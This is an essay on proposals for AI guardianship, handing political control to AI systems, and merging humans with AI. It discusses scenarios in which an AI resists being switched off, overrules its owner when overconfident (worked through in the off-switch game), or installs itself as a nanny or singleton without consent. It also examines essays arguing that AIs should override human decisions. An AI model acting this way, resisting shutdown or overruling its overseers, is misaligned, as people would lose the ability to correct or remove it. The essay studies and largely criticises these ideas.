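In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner is strong but a little deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation, and they call the one real navigator a useless stargazer. Plato thought cities would go on suffering until philosophers ruled them. His rulers train until they are fifty, own almost nothing and may lie to the public for its own good.

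The political scientist Robert Dahl called this system guardianship and took it more seriously than most democrats do. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he accepts that governing takes skill but argues that good guardians would also have to know what is good for people and reliably want to bring it about. Technical skill isn't enough, because even decisions that look technical usually involve a choice between values. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people would die if a port stayed open, but she can't work out from her training how many jobs are worth losing to prevent one death.

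Dahl also distinguishes between delegating a decision and giving it up. Patients who follow a doctor's advice can later ignore it or find another doctor, but citizens under guardians can't disobey or replace them, so they have to choose the right guardians the first time. In an earlier book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had in effect already let a small group of guardians decide about nuclear war.

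An AI guardian would weaken some of these objections, because it could know far more about epidemics and budgets than any official and would have no relatives to enrich. But its knowledge wouldn't make it any easier to decide what goals society should pursue, or to remove the guardian if it governed badly.

### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

An AI could try to work out what people would want if they understood their situation better. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligence would predict what all people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people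 they wish they were. It would then act where many people's predicted wishes agree.

Such predictions can go wrong, and Yudkowsky defines three quantities to keep track of this.

- Spread is high when nobody can predict what the person would want.
- Muddle is high when the person's wishes contradict each other.
- Distance is high when it would be hard to explain the result to the person as they are today.

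Suppose the residents of the port city oppose a quarantine because of a rumour that the virus is harmless. They would change their minds if they saw the hospital's figures, so the distance is short. If the AI predicted that wiser residents would abandon the sea altogether, for reasons nobody alive could follow, the distance would be very long. Yudkowsky wants distance to weaken instructions to act much more than warnings. The AI might therefore stop the residents from doing something they would regret, but it should not move them inland. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

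In a message from the same year, Yudkowsky denied that such an AI would be an outside ruler. He wrote that if it worked, people's collective volition would make the decisions, including those about the AI's own code. This is true only if the predictions are accurate, and over long distances people have no way to check them. A resident who objected to the quarantine would be opposed by a better-informed version of herself, who supposedly agreed to it.

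Yudkowsky recognizes this danger when the guardian is human. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, presumably because it would predict better and would lack people's evolved urge to meddle. These are good reasons to trust its predictions more than a politician's. But correctly predicting that someone would consent is not the same as getting her consent, which she could later withdraw.

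### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought nobody had any idea how to build a superintelligence that would stay friendly. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he suggested a temporary, less intelligent guardian. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would help to abolish disease and scarcity, and prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would have to give up control within 200 years. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considered a nanny that holds back superintelligence for ever.

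Goertzel's argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can realistically stop technology from advancing.
2. As it advances, smaller and less skilled groups can do more damage.
3. People will become less able to monitor dangerous technology.
4. A nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably turn out well.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

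The fourth premise is the most doubtful. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the same problems as building a friendly superintelligence. An AI that runs the world's robots has to interpret its instructions correctly, and people might have to live with a mistake for two centuries. Goertzel admits he has no perfect solution but thinks the alternatives are worse. He also dismisses Omohundro's argument about power-seeking because he thinks it applies only to AIs with rivals of similar strength. That seems wrong, since Russell's coffee-fetching robot has no rivals and would still resist being switched off.

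Goertzel's safeguards are also weaker than they first appear. The nanny should avoid anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, but it decides for itself what they would oppose, without a vote. At the end of its term it passes control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. He also accepts that one party might install the nanny "without asking everybody else's permission", which would make it a takeover as well as a guardianship.

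Goertzel says he hates bosses, but he defends an AI nanny as he would defend government, as offensive but necessary. The comparison is only partly good. People have removed many governments, often because soldiers changed sides, and the nanny's robots would not change sides.

### Bostrom's singleton

A nanny of this kind would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In a 2006 essay, he explains that the agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a superintelligence. It must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy, but it doesn't have to be good.

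A good singleton could end arms races and the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. For example, a port city could keep its human epidemiologists without losing business to a nearby city, because the singleton could hold both to the same rule. But if the singleton were bad, no rival could restrain it and people would have nowhere to flee.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that a superintelligent singleton wouldn't hold together, because a mind that keeps improving itself can't stay rationally unified. The result would be many new forms of life competing without restraint. If so, a superintelligence could be neither a permanent tyrant nor a permanent guardian. But a singleton may need only enough cohesion to defeat its rivals, and empires full of quarrelling factions have ruled for centuries.

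### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can dominate AI much smarter than they are. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. An AI that cared about people like this would not want to remove the instinct, because it would not want them to die. One argument that AI might take over is that it would protect its goals, and the same reasoning suggests it would protect a goal of looking after people. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how engineers could give AI such an instinct.

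Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own, in which an AI can pursue only the objectives people give it, within guardrails such as empathy and submission to humans. The two proposals differ more than LeCun's description suggests, because a mother looks after her baby without taking orders from it.

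The relationship between a mother and her baby is some evidence that a weaker being can be safe with a stronger one, but not that it keeps its agency. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it has no say in where the family lives, and she will have it vaccinated however loudly it screams. Babies also grow up and take over their own affairs, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

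### The off-switch game

LeCun wants to build obedience into AI, but an AI could also have a reason to defer to people if they might know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, shows how this could work with a robot that is considering an action but isn't sure its owner would want it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

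Suppose the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. If the owner always knows whether the action is good, waiting for the owner to decide yields 6 on average, because the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one. A robot whose only goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences will therefore leave the off switch alone, even without a rule against touching it.

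Real owners make mistakes. Let $e$ be the probability that the owner makes the wrong choice, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Waiting then yields

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

This is better than 2 only while $e$ is below 0.4. Now suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting yields 9 and waiting yields $9.5 - 10e$, so the limit falls to 0.05. In general, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least 0.5, waiting is better only while

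$$e < 1 - p$$

The robot should therefore defer to its owner only while the owner is less likely than the robot to be wrong. As the robot becomes more confident, it gains a reason to overrule even a fairly sensible owner, although its only goal is still to help.

The robot may be overconfident. Suppose it believes it is right 95 per cent of the time but is right only 60 per cent of the time, and its owner errs 10 per cent of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5. People would most need the off switch in this situation, but the robot could not tell from its own reasoning that it should wait.

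The game also gives no value to people making their own decisions. If the robot counted that as worth $v$, waiting would be better whenever $e < 1 - p + v/10$. With $v = 2$ and 95 per cent confidence, the limit on $e$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25. Dahl's disagreement with Plato is partly about how large $v$ should be. A designer could make $v$ large enough for the robot always to defer, but then the robot would let its owner make a terrible mistake.

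### The case for overruling people

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions because they could surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. On this view, engineers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution did not shape humans with any such aim. Some decisions about superintelligence may also be needed faster than any person or parliament could make them.

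Bentham's Bulldog would hand control to AIs only after they met six conditions. There should be strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want and intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. They should also have done well in lower-stakes jobs, such as running a company. Current models fail at least the consistency condition.

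Bentham's Bulldog replies to the worry about disenfranchisement that voters already hand power to representatives. But voters can dismiss a representative, so electing one is delegation in Dahl's sense. Another reply is that AIs may deserve political rights. If they could vote, there could soon be so many of them that they would make nearly every decision, even though people never handed over power at any single moment. That might be fair to the AIs, but people would still lose the ability to overrule anyone.

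Bentham's Bulldog also thinks people would probably refuse to create a world they found unappealing, even if they learned that morality required it. On this account, that refusal is a reason to let AIs decide, while someone who agrees with Dahl would see it as a reason not to. The two sides would disagree even if everyone knew the AI was wise and well-meaning, so no test of its alignment could settle the matter.

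### Alexander's graded visions

In autumn 2026 a dispute over handing control to AIs spread from essays to the heads of the AI companies. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander objected that critics were confusing two views. Successionists, as he describes them, want AIs to take over at people's expense. "Handoverism" is the view that people should put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests well. He regards the state as a service provider. Cities would use robots to collect rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He describes five versions of handoverism, from weakest to strongest.

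The weakest, "Kemalist AI", is a response to human tyrants. Like Kulveit and his co-authors, Alexander worries that a would-be dictator with AI would no longer need cooperative workers and soldiers. Dividing control of a robot army among several officials would not be enough, because the officials could conspire. Alexander's solution is to align the AI soldiers with democracy, so that they would refuse to join any coup. The AIs that control nuclear missiles in *AI 2040* have a similar job.

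Dean Ball describes the same danger in *These Parchment Barriers* but wants people to remain in charge. He leads a team at OpenAI that studies how a free society could survive advanced AI.

The name "Kemalist" presumably refers to the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. The precedent is not encouraging, since the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and the regime that followed the first coup hanged the prime minister. An army loyal to democracy has to decide what democracy requires, for example when two candidates both claim to have won and the courts are divided. Human soldiers might disagree about this, which limits what any general can do, but thousands of copies of one AI would probably reach the same decision.

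In the next version, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. Alexander asks readers whether they would vote for a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, if it were wiser, more honest and closer to their opinions than any human candidate. He expects many to dispute the premise, and they have some reason to, because real voters would have to judge the candidate by its record and by assurances from the company that made it.

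The "Parliament of Angels" gives every citizen an AI representative that learns their political views and votes as they would if they had more knowledge and thousands of hours to negotiate. This resembles extrapolated volition, but it extrapolates less far from citizens' current views and lets them override the AI and vote directly. Alexander notes that interest groups in California put forward ballot measures with attractive titles and hide large payments to themselves in the text. An AI that read every measure in full would notice these payments. But if one company trained all the representatives, a slight bias in the training could shift millions of votes in the same direction.

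### Teslo's objection about consent

Alexander calls the strongest version of AI guardianship "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as suggesting that once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they could ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. She also argues that even if the AI were kind, people would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation.

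Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, and her evidence that such views are common there comes largely from conversations. In one, an employee of a large AI company told her casually that he didn't prefer rule by an AI but could see no other outcome. These conversations can't show how many people in the industry agree with him, but her objection doesn't depend on the number.

Alexander's AI president has to win an election. A godlike AI could also win a referendum, but people born fifty years later would have no vote on whether to keep it. That seems the most serious problem with consent to the strongest form of AI guardianship, because even a unanimous decision today would bind them.

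Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* warns that debating whether machine gods will be good or evil discards crucial information. This is a fair criticism of "God" and "President Claude", which both begin with an AI that is already wise and aligned, and leave out the company that trains it, updates it and can withdraw it from sale.

### The dispute between AI companies

Ball named the view in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, which OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus* with a note that the opinions are his own. He argues that many people in the technology industry expect human primacy to end but rarely say so. He describes it ending through gradual disempowerment, which begins when competition leads managers to leave more and more of a company's decisions to AI.

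The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with Ball's aim but finds his alternative unattractive. By its account, he would restrict dangerous knowledge about AI to a trusted few and might nationalise the industry. Humans would stay in charge under this approach, though perhaps only a small number of them.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that executives elsewhere were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old company slide that mentioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including his February comment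 to the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI.

Two rivals had already spoken against handover. Altman told a *New York Times* conference in November that gradually handing society's future over to AI was a "terrible idea", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society. In the same post, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he argued that AI should give all humans greater agency, but that this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

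Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the reply at length on his blog, thezvi. Amodei points out that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, which he doubts, he would not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he applies the same argument to government by AI. His argument is close to Dahl's answer to Plato, and in the off-switch game it amounts to giving $v$ a very high value.

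Axios stood by its report. The report and the denial are partly about different things, since employees can hold a view that their chief executive rejects. Unnamed sources can show that some employees hold that view, but not how many. The slide is also weak evidence because, according to Obsolete, co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote the phrase in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for a better world. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, though he wonders what democratic control would mean in practice.

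All these executives also had commercial reasons for the positions they took. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that Anthropic had gone public the week before. Its rivals could gain from presenting it as the company that wants machines to rule. Amodei accused them of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

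Obsolete argues that if AI is as transformative as Amodei and his rivals believe, a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build it. Individuals choosing to leave particular decisions to machines is very different from a small group making that choice permanently for everyone.

### Mowshowitz's challenge to the opponents

Mowshowitz doesn't like handover either, but he argues that its opponents lack a workable alternative. As far as he can tell, every other proposal except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last.

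Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by Barak to keep humans in control with the help of AIs that monitor other AIs. The aligned AIs would have to remain more capable than the misaligned ones, which would have to stay too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that people will lose control on the current path. Mowshowitz replies that the plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to impose one.

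The claim about instability is plausible for the reasons that Kulveit and his co-authors give about competition. Those reasons suggest that handover may be hard to avoid, but not that it would be good. Not building superintelligence is also unstable unless somebody can stop everyone else from building it, and even *AI 2040* doesn't expect a pause to last for ever. Mowshowitz's challenge therefore also applies to his own preferred option, though a pause that eventually failed might still leave time to find something better.

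### Automating tasks and transferring government

Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would limit AI's freedom to build its own successors, for example, and might slow some uses to give people time to adapt to losing their jobs.

This distinction resolves some of the apparent conflict with his earlier remarks. An AI that drives an ambulance makes life-critical decisions every few seconds, but the city still decides where the ambulances go and can hire human drivers again. If the AI also decides which districts get ambulances, how much to spend on them and whether anyone may appeal, it is governing. The distinction depends less on how dangerous a decision is than on whether people can change the AI's aims and overrule the result.

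Giving AI many separate tasks can still amount to letting it govern. The port city might automate its virus tests, then its forecasts, then the supply of food to closed districts, and leave the quarantine decision to the mayor. Each step would be reasonable, but the mayor would end up choosing between options prepared by AI systems, using information that only those systems could check. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, in which case people could keep all their formal powers without knowing how to use them.

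The table applies the three questions about agency to the main proposals, beginning with ordinary automation.

| Arrangement | Who sets the aims? | Who can refuse or overrule? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drives ambulances | The city | The city | Yes, if it can still find drivers |
| Parliament of Angels | Citizens, as their AIs understand them | Each citizen, by voting directly | Yes, if enough citizens still follow the issues |
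| President Claude | Voters choose the AI, which then uses its judgement | Legislators, courts and voters | Yes, at the next election |
| Kemalist AI | Whoever defines democracy for the army | Voters on policy, nobody on the use of force | Probably not |
| AI Nanny | Its designers | The nanny judges what a majority would oppose | Not during its term, and then another AI takes over |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | People's predicted wishes | Nobody directly | Only if the AI predicts that people would want to |
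| "God" | The AI | Nobody | No |

Alexander ranks his visions from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", leaves nearly all of politics to people, but it may be harder to undo than "President Claude", because an AI army could treat any attempt to replace it as the beginning of a coup. If an AI president lost an election and refused to leave office, only the armed forces could remove it, and by then they might be AIs too.

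## Arguments for and against merging with AI

Dahl's case against guardians assumes that the guardians and the people they govern are separate beings. The main attraction of merger is that people who joined their minds to AI might gain its abilities without having to obey it. "Merger" can refer to three arrangements, and an argument for one may not support the others.

- Reliance on software: a person does much of their thinking with a program outside the body, like the health minister who has consulted the same assistant for twenty years.
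- Implants: a device in the body exchanges signals with the brain, and some of the thinking happens in the device or in a computer connected to it.
- Uploading: a computer runs a copy of a person's mind, whether or not the original brain survives.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, gives a serious argument for saying that someone has merged with a phone, though this sounds like an exaggeration. Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside it. For example, players of the computer game Tetris can turn a falling shape in their heads, which takes about a second, or on the screen with a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, most people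 would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and does the same. They argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, so Otto must have believed it too, although his belief was in the notebook. The argument depends on Otto consulting the notebook constantly, finding things in it easily, trusting it automatically, and having accepted each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself extends into his notebook, and that interfering with someone's surroundings could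 sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person.

If they are right, a heavy user of an AI assistant may already be a sort of cyborg, without any surgery. The health minister's program is always available and easy to consult. But it meets the third condition only if she accepts its answers automatically, so the less she checks them, the stronger the case for counting the program as part of her mind.

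The fourth condition is harder for an AI to meet, because the minister's assistant produces answers she has never seen, whereas Otto wrote his own entries. If a company supplied Otto's notebook and changed "53rd" to "51st" overnight, he would walk to 51st Street. By the first three conditions he would believe the museum was there, although nobody had persuaded him. Clark and Chalmers raise the question of a tampered notebook but don't settle it, and they aren't sure that the fourth condition is necessary for belief. For human agency it may be the most important of the four, because it separates what Otto put in his mind from what somebody else put there.

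Many philosophers reject the idea entirely. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that a tool connected to a thinking person, such as a pencil, need not do any thinking itself. Brie Gertler finds the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about calculators. She replies that stored information isn't part of the mind, even when it is stored in Inga's brain, and that only what is passing through a person's mind at the moment counts. Clark and Chalmers had called this view extreme but perhaps the most consistent way to resist their argument. The dispute is largely about where to draw the boundary of the mind, but Otto needs to know who can edit his notebook regardless of the answer.

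### The competitive argument

The usual argument for implants is that people will have to enhance themselves to keep up with AI. In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argues that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, because scientific advances eventually happen if physics allows them. He expects two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict, so he would rather have one team and thinks a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people could become the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has no further role.

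Elon Musk made a similar argument in Dubai the same year. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says human brains need to merge with AI*, he said that people would have to merge with machines to avoid becoming redundant, and that the main limit was how fast information could move between brain and machine, especially out of the brain. He had helped found Neuralink, which makes brain-computer interfaces, the year before. Ball, who later criticised the industry's acceptance of handover, makes a version of the argument in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

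As evidence that the merge had already begun, Altman wrote that phones control people, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that he had found the algorithms very hard to resist. These are examples of people losing agency to software. If merging has been like this so far, a closer connection could make them lose more.

Hudson (2017) points out in *We're not in the merge* that the machines would have to want to bring people with them, a step missing from the argument for merging. An AI that was better than people at everything would gain little from a human partner. If it cared about people, it would already be aligned and they would be fairly safe without merging, but if it didn't, an implant would give it access to their brains. Merger therefore can't replace alignment, although it might still help people supervise AIs that weren't yet far ahead of them.

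A merged person would also have trouble keeping up. Suppose the brain does a share $h$ of the work in reaching a decision, at its usual speed, while the machine does the rest $s$ times as fast as a brain would. The merged person is then faster than an ordinary one by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If the brain does a tenth of the work and the machine part is 1,000 times as fast, the merged person is only about 9.9 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast machine would raise this to just 10, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. An AI with no human part would be 1,000 times as fast. To become 100 times as fast, the merged person would have to reduce the brain's share of the work to less than 1 per cent. So competition, the supposed reason for merging, also gives people a reason to keep shrinking the human part.

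A person who does a small share of the work can still make the decision. A judge may spend only an hour on a case that her clerks have prepared for a month, but she decides it. However, she learned the law before she met them, and she can send them back for another argument. If a merged official's machine part selected the evidence, listed the options and predicted the results, the human part might have time only to approve its recommendation. The best test would be to see which part prevailed when the two disagreed. This test might fail if the implant could influence what its owner wanted, because the disagreements would stop.

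### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Supporters of uploading often begin with a thought experiment. In *Mind Children*, Moravec describes a robot surgeon that opens a conscious patient's skull. It scans a thin layer of his brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient can press a button to try the program in place of that layer. When he notices no difference, the surgeon makes the change permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and a computer does all his thinking. Other versions replace one neuron at a time with an electronic part that does the same job.

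Chalmers has argued that the patient would probably remain conscious. If his experience gradually faded as the electronic parts took over, he would still insist that he saw bright red when he saw only a faint pink, because the parts do exactly what the neurons did. He would be rational and attentive but badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers thinks this is much less plausible than his experience not fading.

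A further question is whether the patient would still be the same person. In a 2010 paper, Chalmers imagines replacing a man's brain 1 per cent at a time. The man seems to survive the first replacement, and there is no obvious later point at which he would die, so perhaps he survives them all. But many small changes can add up to a large one. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but someone who keeps taking grains will eventually have no heap left.

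In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from such cases. He thought the question "Is it still me?" might have no answer somewhere in the middle of the series, and that this shouldn't worry anyone. On his view, what matters is that someone is connected in the right way to the patient's memories, intentions and character. He also imagined a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy on Mars, and argued that this would be about as good as ordinary survival.

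Most people find copying more disturbing than gradual replacement, and Parfit's example helps explain why. In another version, the machine leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he has only a few days to live. He can talk to his copy on Mars. He would naturally think that he is about to die and that the copy is somebody else. If so, it is hard to see how destroying him a few days earlier could have turned the copy into him. Parfit replied that the copy would carry on everything that matters, even if it was a different person. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is safer, because the original and the copy never exist side by side.

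Susan Schneider is more cautious. In *Artificial You* (2019) she argues that a mind isn't a program, so running the right program may not keep a person alive, and people who merged with AI gradually might kill themselves without realising it. She suggests temporarily replacing part of someone's brain with a chip and asking whether they have lost any experience. This test could expose a bad chip, but a perfect one would pass whether or not the experience remained, because it would produce the same answers as the original tissue.

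These arguments also don't cover the enhancements that supporters of merger need. The replacement parts in Moravec's and Chalmers's examples do only what the old parts did, so someone who had them all would be no better able to keep up with a superintelligence, except perhaps by thinking faster. To compete, people would need parts that gave them much better memory, planning and judgment than a brain does, and each improvement would weaken the connection to the original person.

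### Who owns the machine part

Even if a person survives merging, someone has to supply the computers. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026), a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, asks who would own the computers that run digital minds and who would be able to merge. Torres answers that the technology billionaires would never let ordinary people join them, and cites their gated communities and bunkers. These are weak evidence about what they would sell. Phones reached billions of people because companies could make money from nearly everyone. It seems at least as likely that companies would offer merger widely, on terms that left them in control of it.

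Something like this has already happened with a medical implant. In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a device that warned her when a seizure was likely. She became much more confident and told researchers that she and the device had become one. Her consent to the trial gave her no say over how it ended. When the company ran out of money, she had to have the device removed, although she and her husband tried to buy it. She said she had lost herself. If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, Leggett may have lost part of her mind when the device was removed.

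An uploaded person would be even more exposed, because the owner of the computer running them could pause, copy, edit or delete them. Laws could forbid this, as they forbid hospitals from experimenting on unconscious patients, but the upload would depend on someone outside to notice a violation.

People who chose not to merge might lose their income if employers could hire someone with an implant who worked ten times as fast. They would still have the right to refuse surgery, but nearly everyone might reluctantly merge without being forced to. This would be a milder outcome than Bernal's human zoo.

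### Danaher's two utopias

The philosopher John Danaher compares merger with being looked after by machines in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He worries that if machines do most of the work and much of the thinking, people will become passive recipients of whatever the machines provide. He examines two ways for people to remain active. In the "Cyborg Utopia", they upgrade themselves with technology so they can keep understanding and running the real world. In the "Virtual Utopia", they leave most of that to machines and devote themselves to games, crafts and simulated worlds, where they choose their own goals.

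The Cyborg Utopia preserves more agency over important matters than life in a virtual world does. An official in the port city who had merged with AI could investigate the virus and close the harbour, and any mistake would have real consequences. A player in a virtual world could lead a simulated city through a simulated plague, and might need just as much courage and skill, but he would have no influence over the system that supplied his food and kept his computer running. Unless other people ran that system, he would be living under an AI guardian.

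Danaher nevertheless prefers the Virtual Utopia, with some reservations. The technology for the Cyborg Utopia is mostly hypothetical. Upgrading might also trap people in the competition for work that automation could have freed them from, and make them more dependent on machines. In his view, goals don't have to affect the outside world to make a life worth living. That may well be true, but it only addresses how to live well. Someone could accept it and still want a vote on who controls infrastructure such as power stations.

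The table answers the three questions about agency for each kind of merger.

| Kind of merger | Who sets the aims? | Who can refuse or overrule? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on software | The user, from the options that the software presents | The user, if they still check its answers and have another source | Easily at first, but less so as they forget how to manage without it |
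| Implants | The user, though the device may affect what they want | The user, if they can switch it off without the manufacturer's help | Sometimes, with surgery and the loss of any abilities that depend on it |
| Uploading | The upload, unless someone edits it | Whoever controls the computer | Not if the process destroyed the brain |

In theory, relying on software leaves people the most agency of the three options. It is also the only one they can adopt without deciding to, because they can simply stop checking their assistant's answers, while an implant requires a consent form and an operation.

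### Successionism

In all three kinds of merger, someone who existed beforehand is supposed to survive. Successionists drop this requirement and see continuity in humans having built the AIs, or in the AIs having inherited human culture. Moravec, for example, accepted that his "mind children" would displace humans.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, reaches a similar conclusion with a more political argument. In a 2025 interview he argued that no single authority decides for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession is inevitable, but that people can choose whether to take pride in the AIs as their offspring or to dread them.

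The first three steps are plausible. The fourth is weaker, since professors don't usually govern countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. People also have children knowing that they will die anyway, whereas Moravec's robots would be the reason humanity had no further generations.

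In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis suggests that building superintelligence might be the meaning of human life. She knows that serving a purpose isn't enough to give life meaning. Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food, and doubted that anyone would embrace this as the meaning of life. Davis thinks superintelligence is a better candidate because it matters on a cosmic scale and could find whatever meaning the universe has. It would also have learned from nearly everything people have written. That connects it to humanity, but only weakly by Parfit's standard, because an AI trained on a woman's letters might know a great deal about her without carrying on any of her plans.

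Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes successionism from the hope that people will turn themselves into digital beings. Torres opposes both and warns that criticism of successionism can make the second look harmless. Torres argues that if some people became vastly more capable than the rest, the others would have no economic use but would still need land and energy. Torres considers it obvious that they would die out, which goes too far, because the powerful sometimes protect people who are of no use to them. But Torres is right that people who don't merge are at risk, since a merger could let its participants survive and still amount to a takeover for everyone else.

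### What Musk meant by a bootloader

Musk has supported several of these positions at different times. In August 2014 he wrote that humans were increasingly likely to be just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, though he hoped they were not. That autumn he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", a phrase Afifi-Sabet (2026) uses in the headline *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon*. He also argued with Google co-founder Larry Page, who accused him of discriminating in favour of his own species. Musk says this dispute led him to help found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, according to Ведомости's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026). Tegmark, who witnessed one of their arguments, describes it in *Life 3.0*.

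By 2017 Musk was recommending merger as necessary to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. In one talk quoted by organism.earth, he called people the bootloader and merger the best case. He still saw a risk in October 2024, when he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad" while raising billions for his own AI company, xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*).

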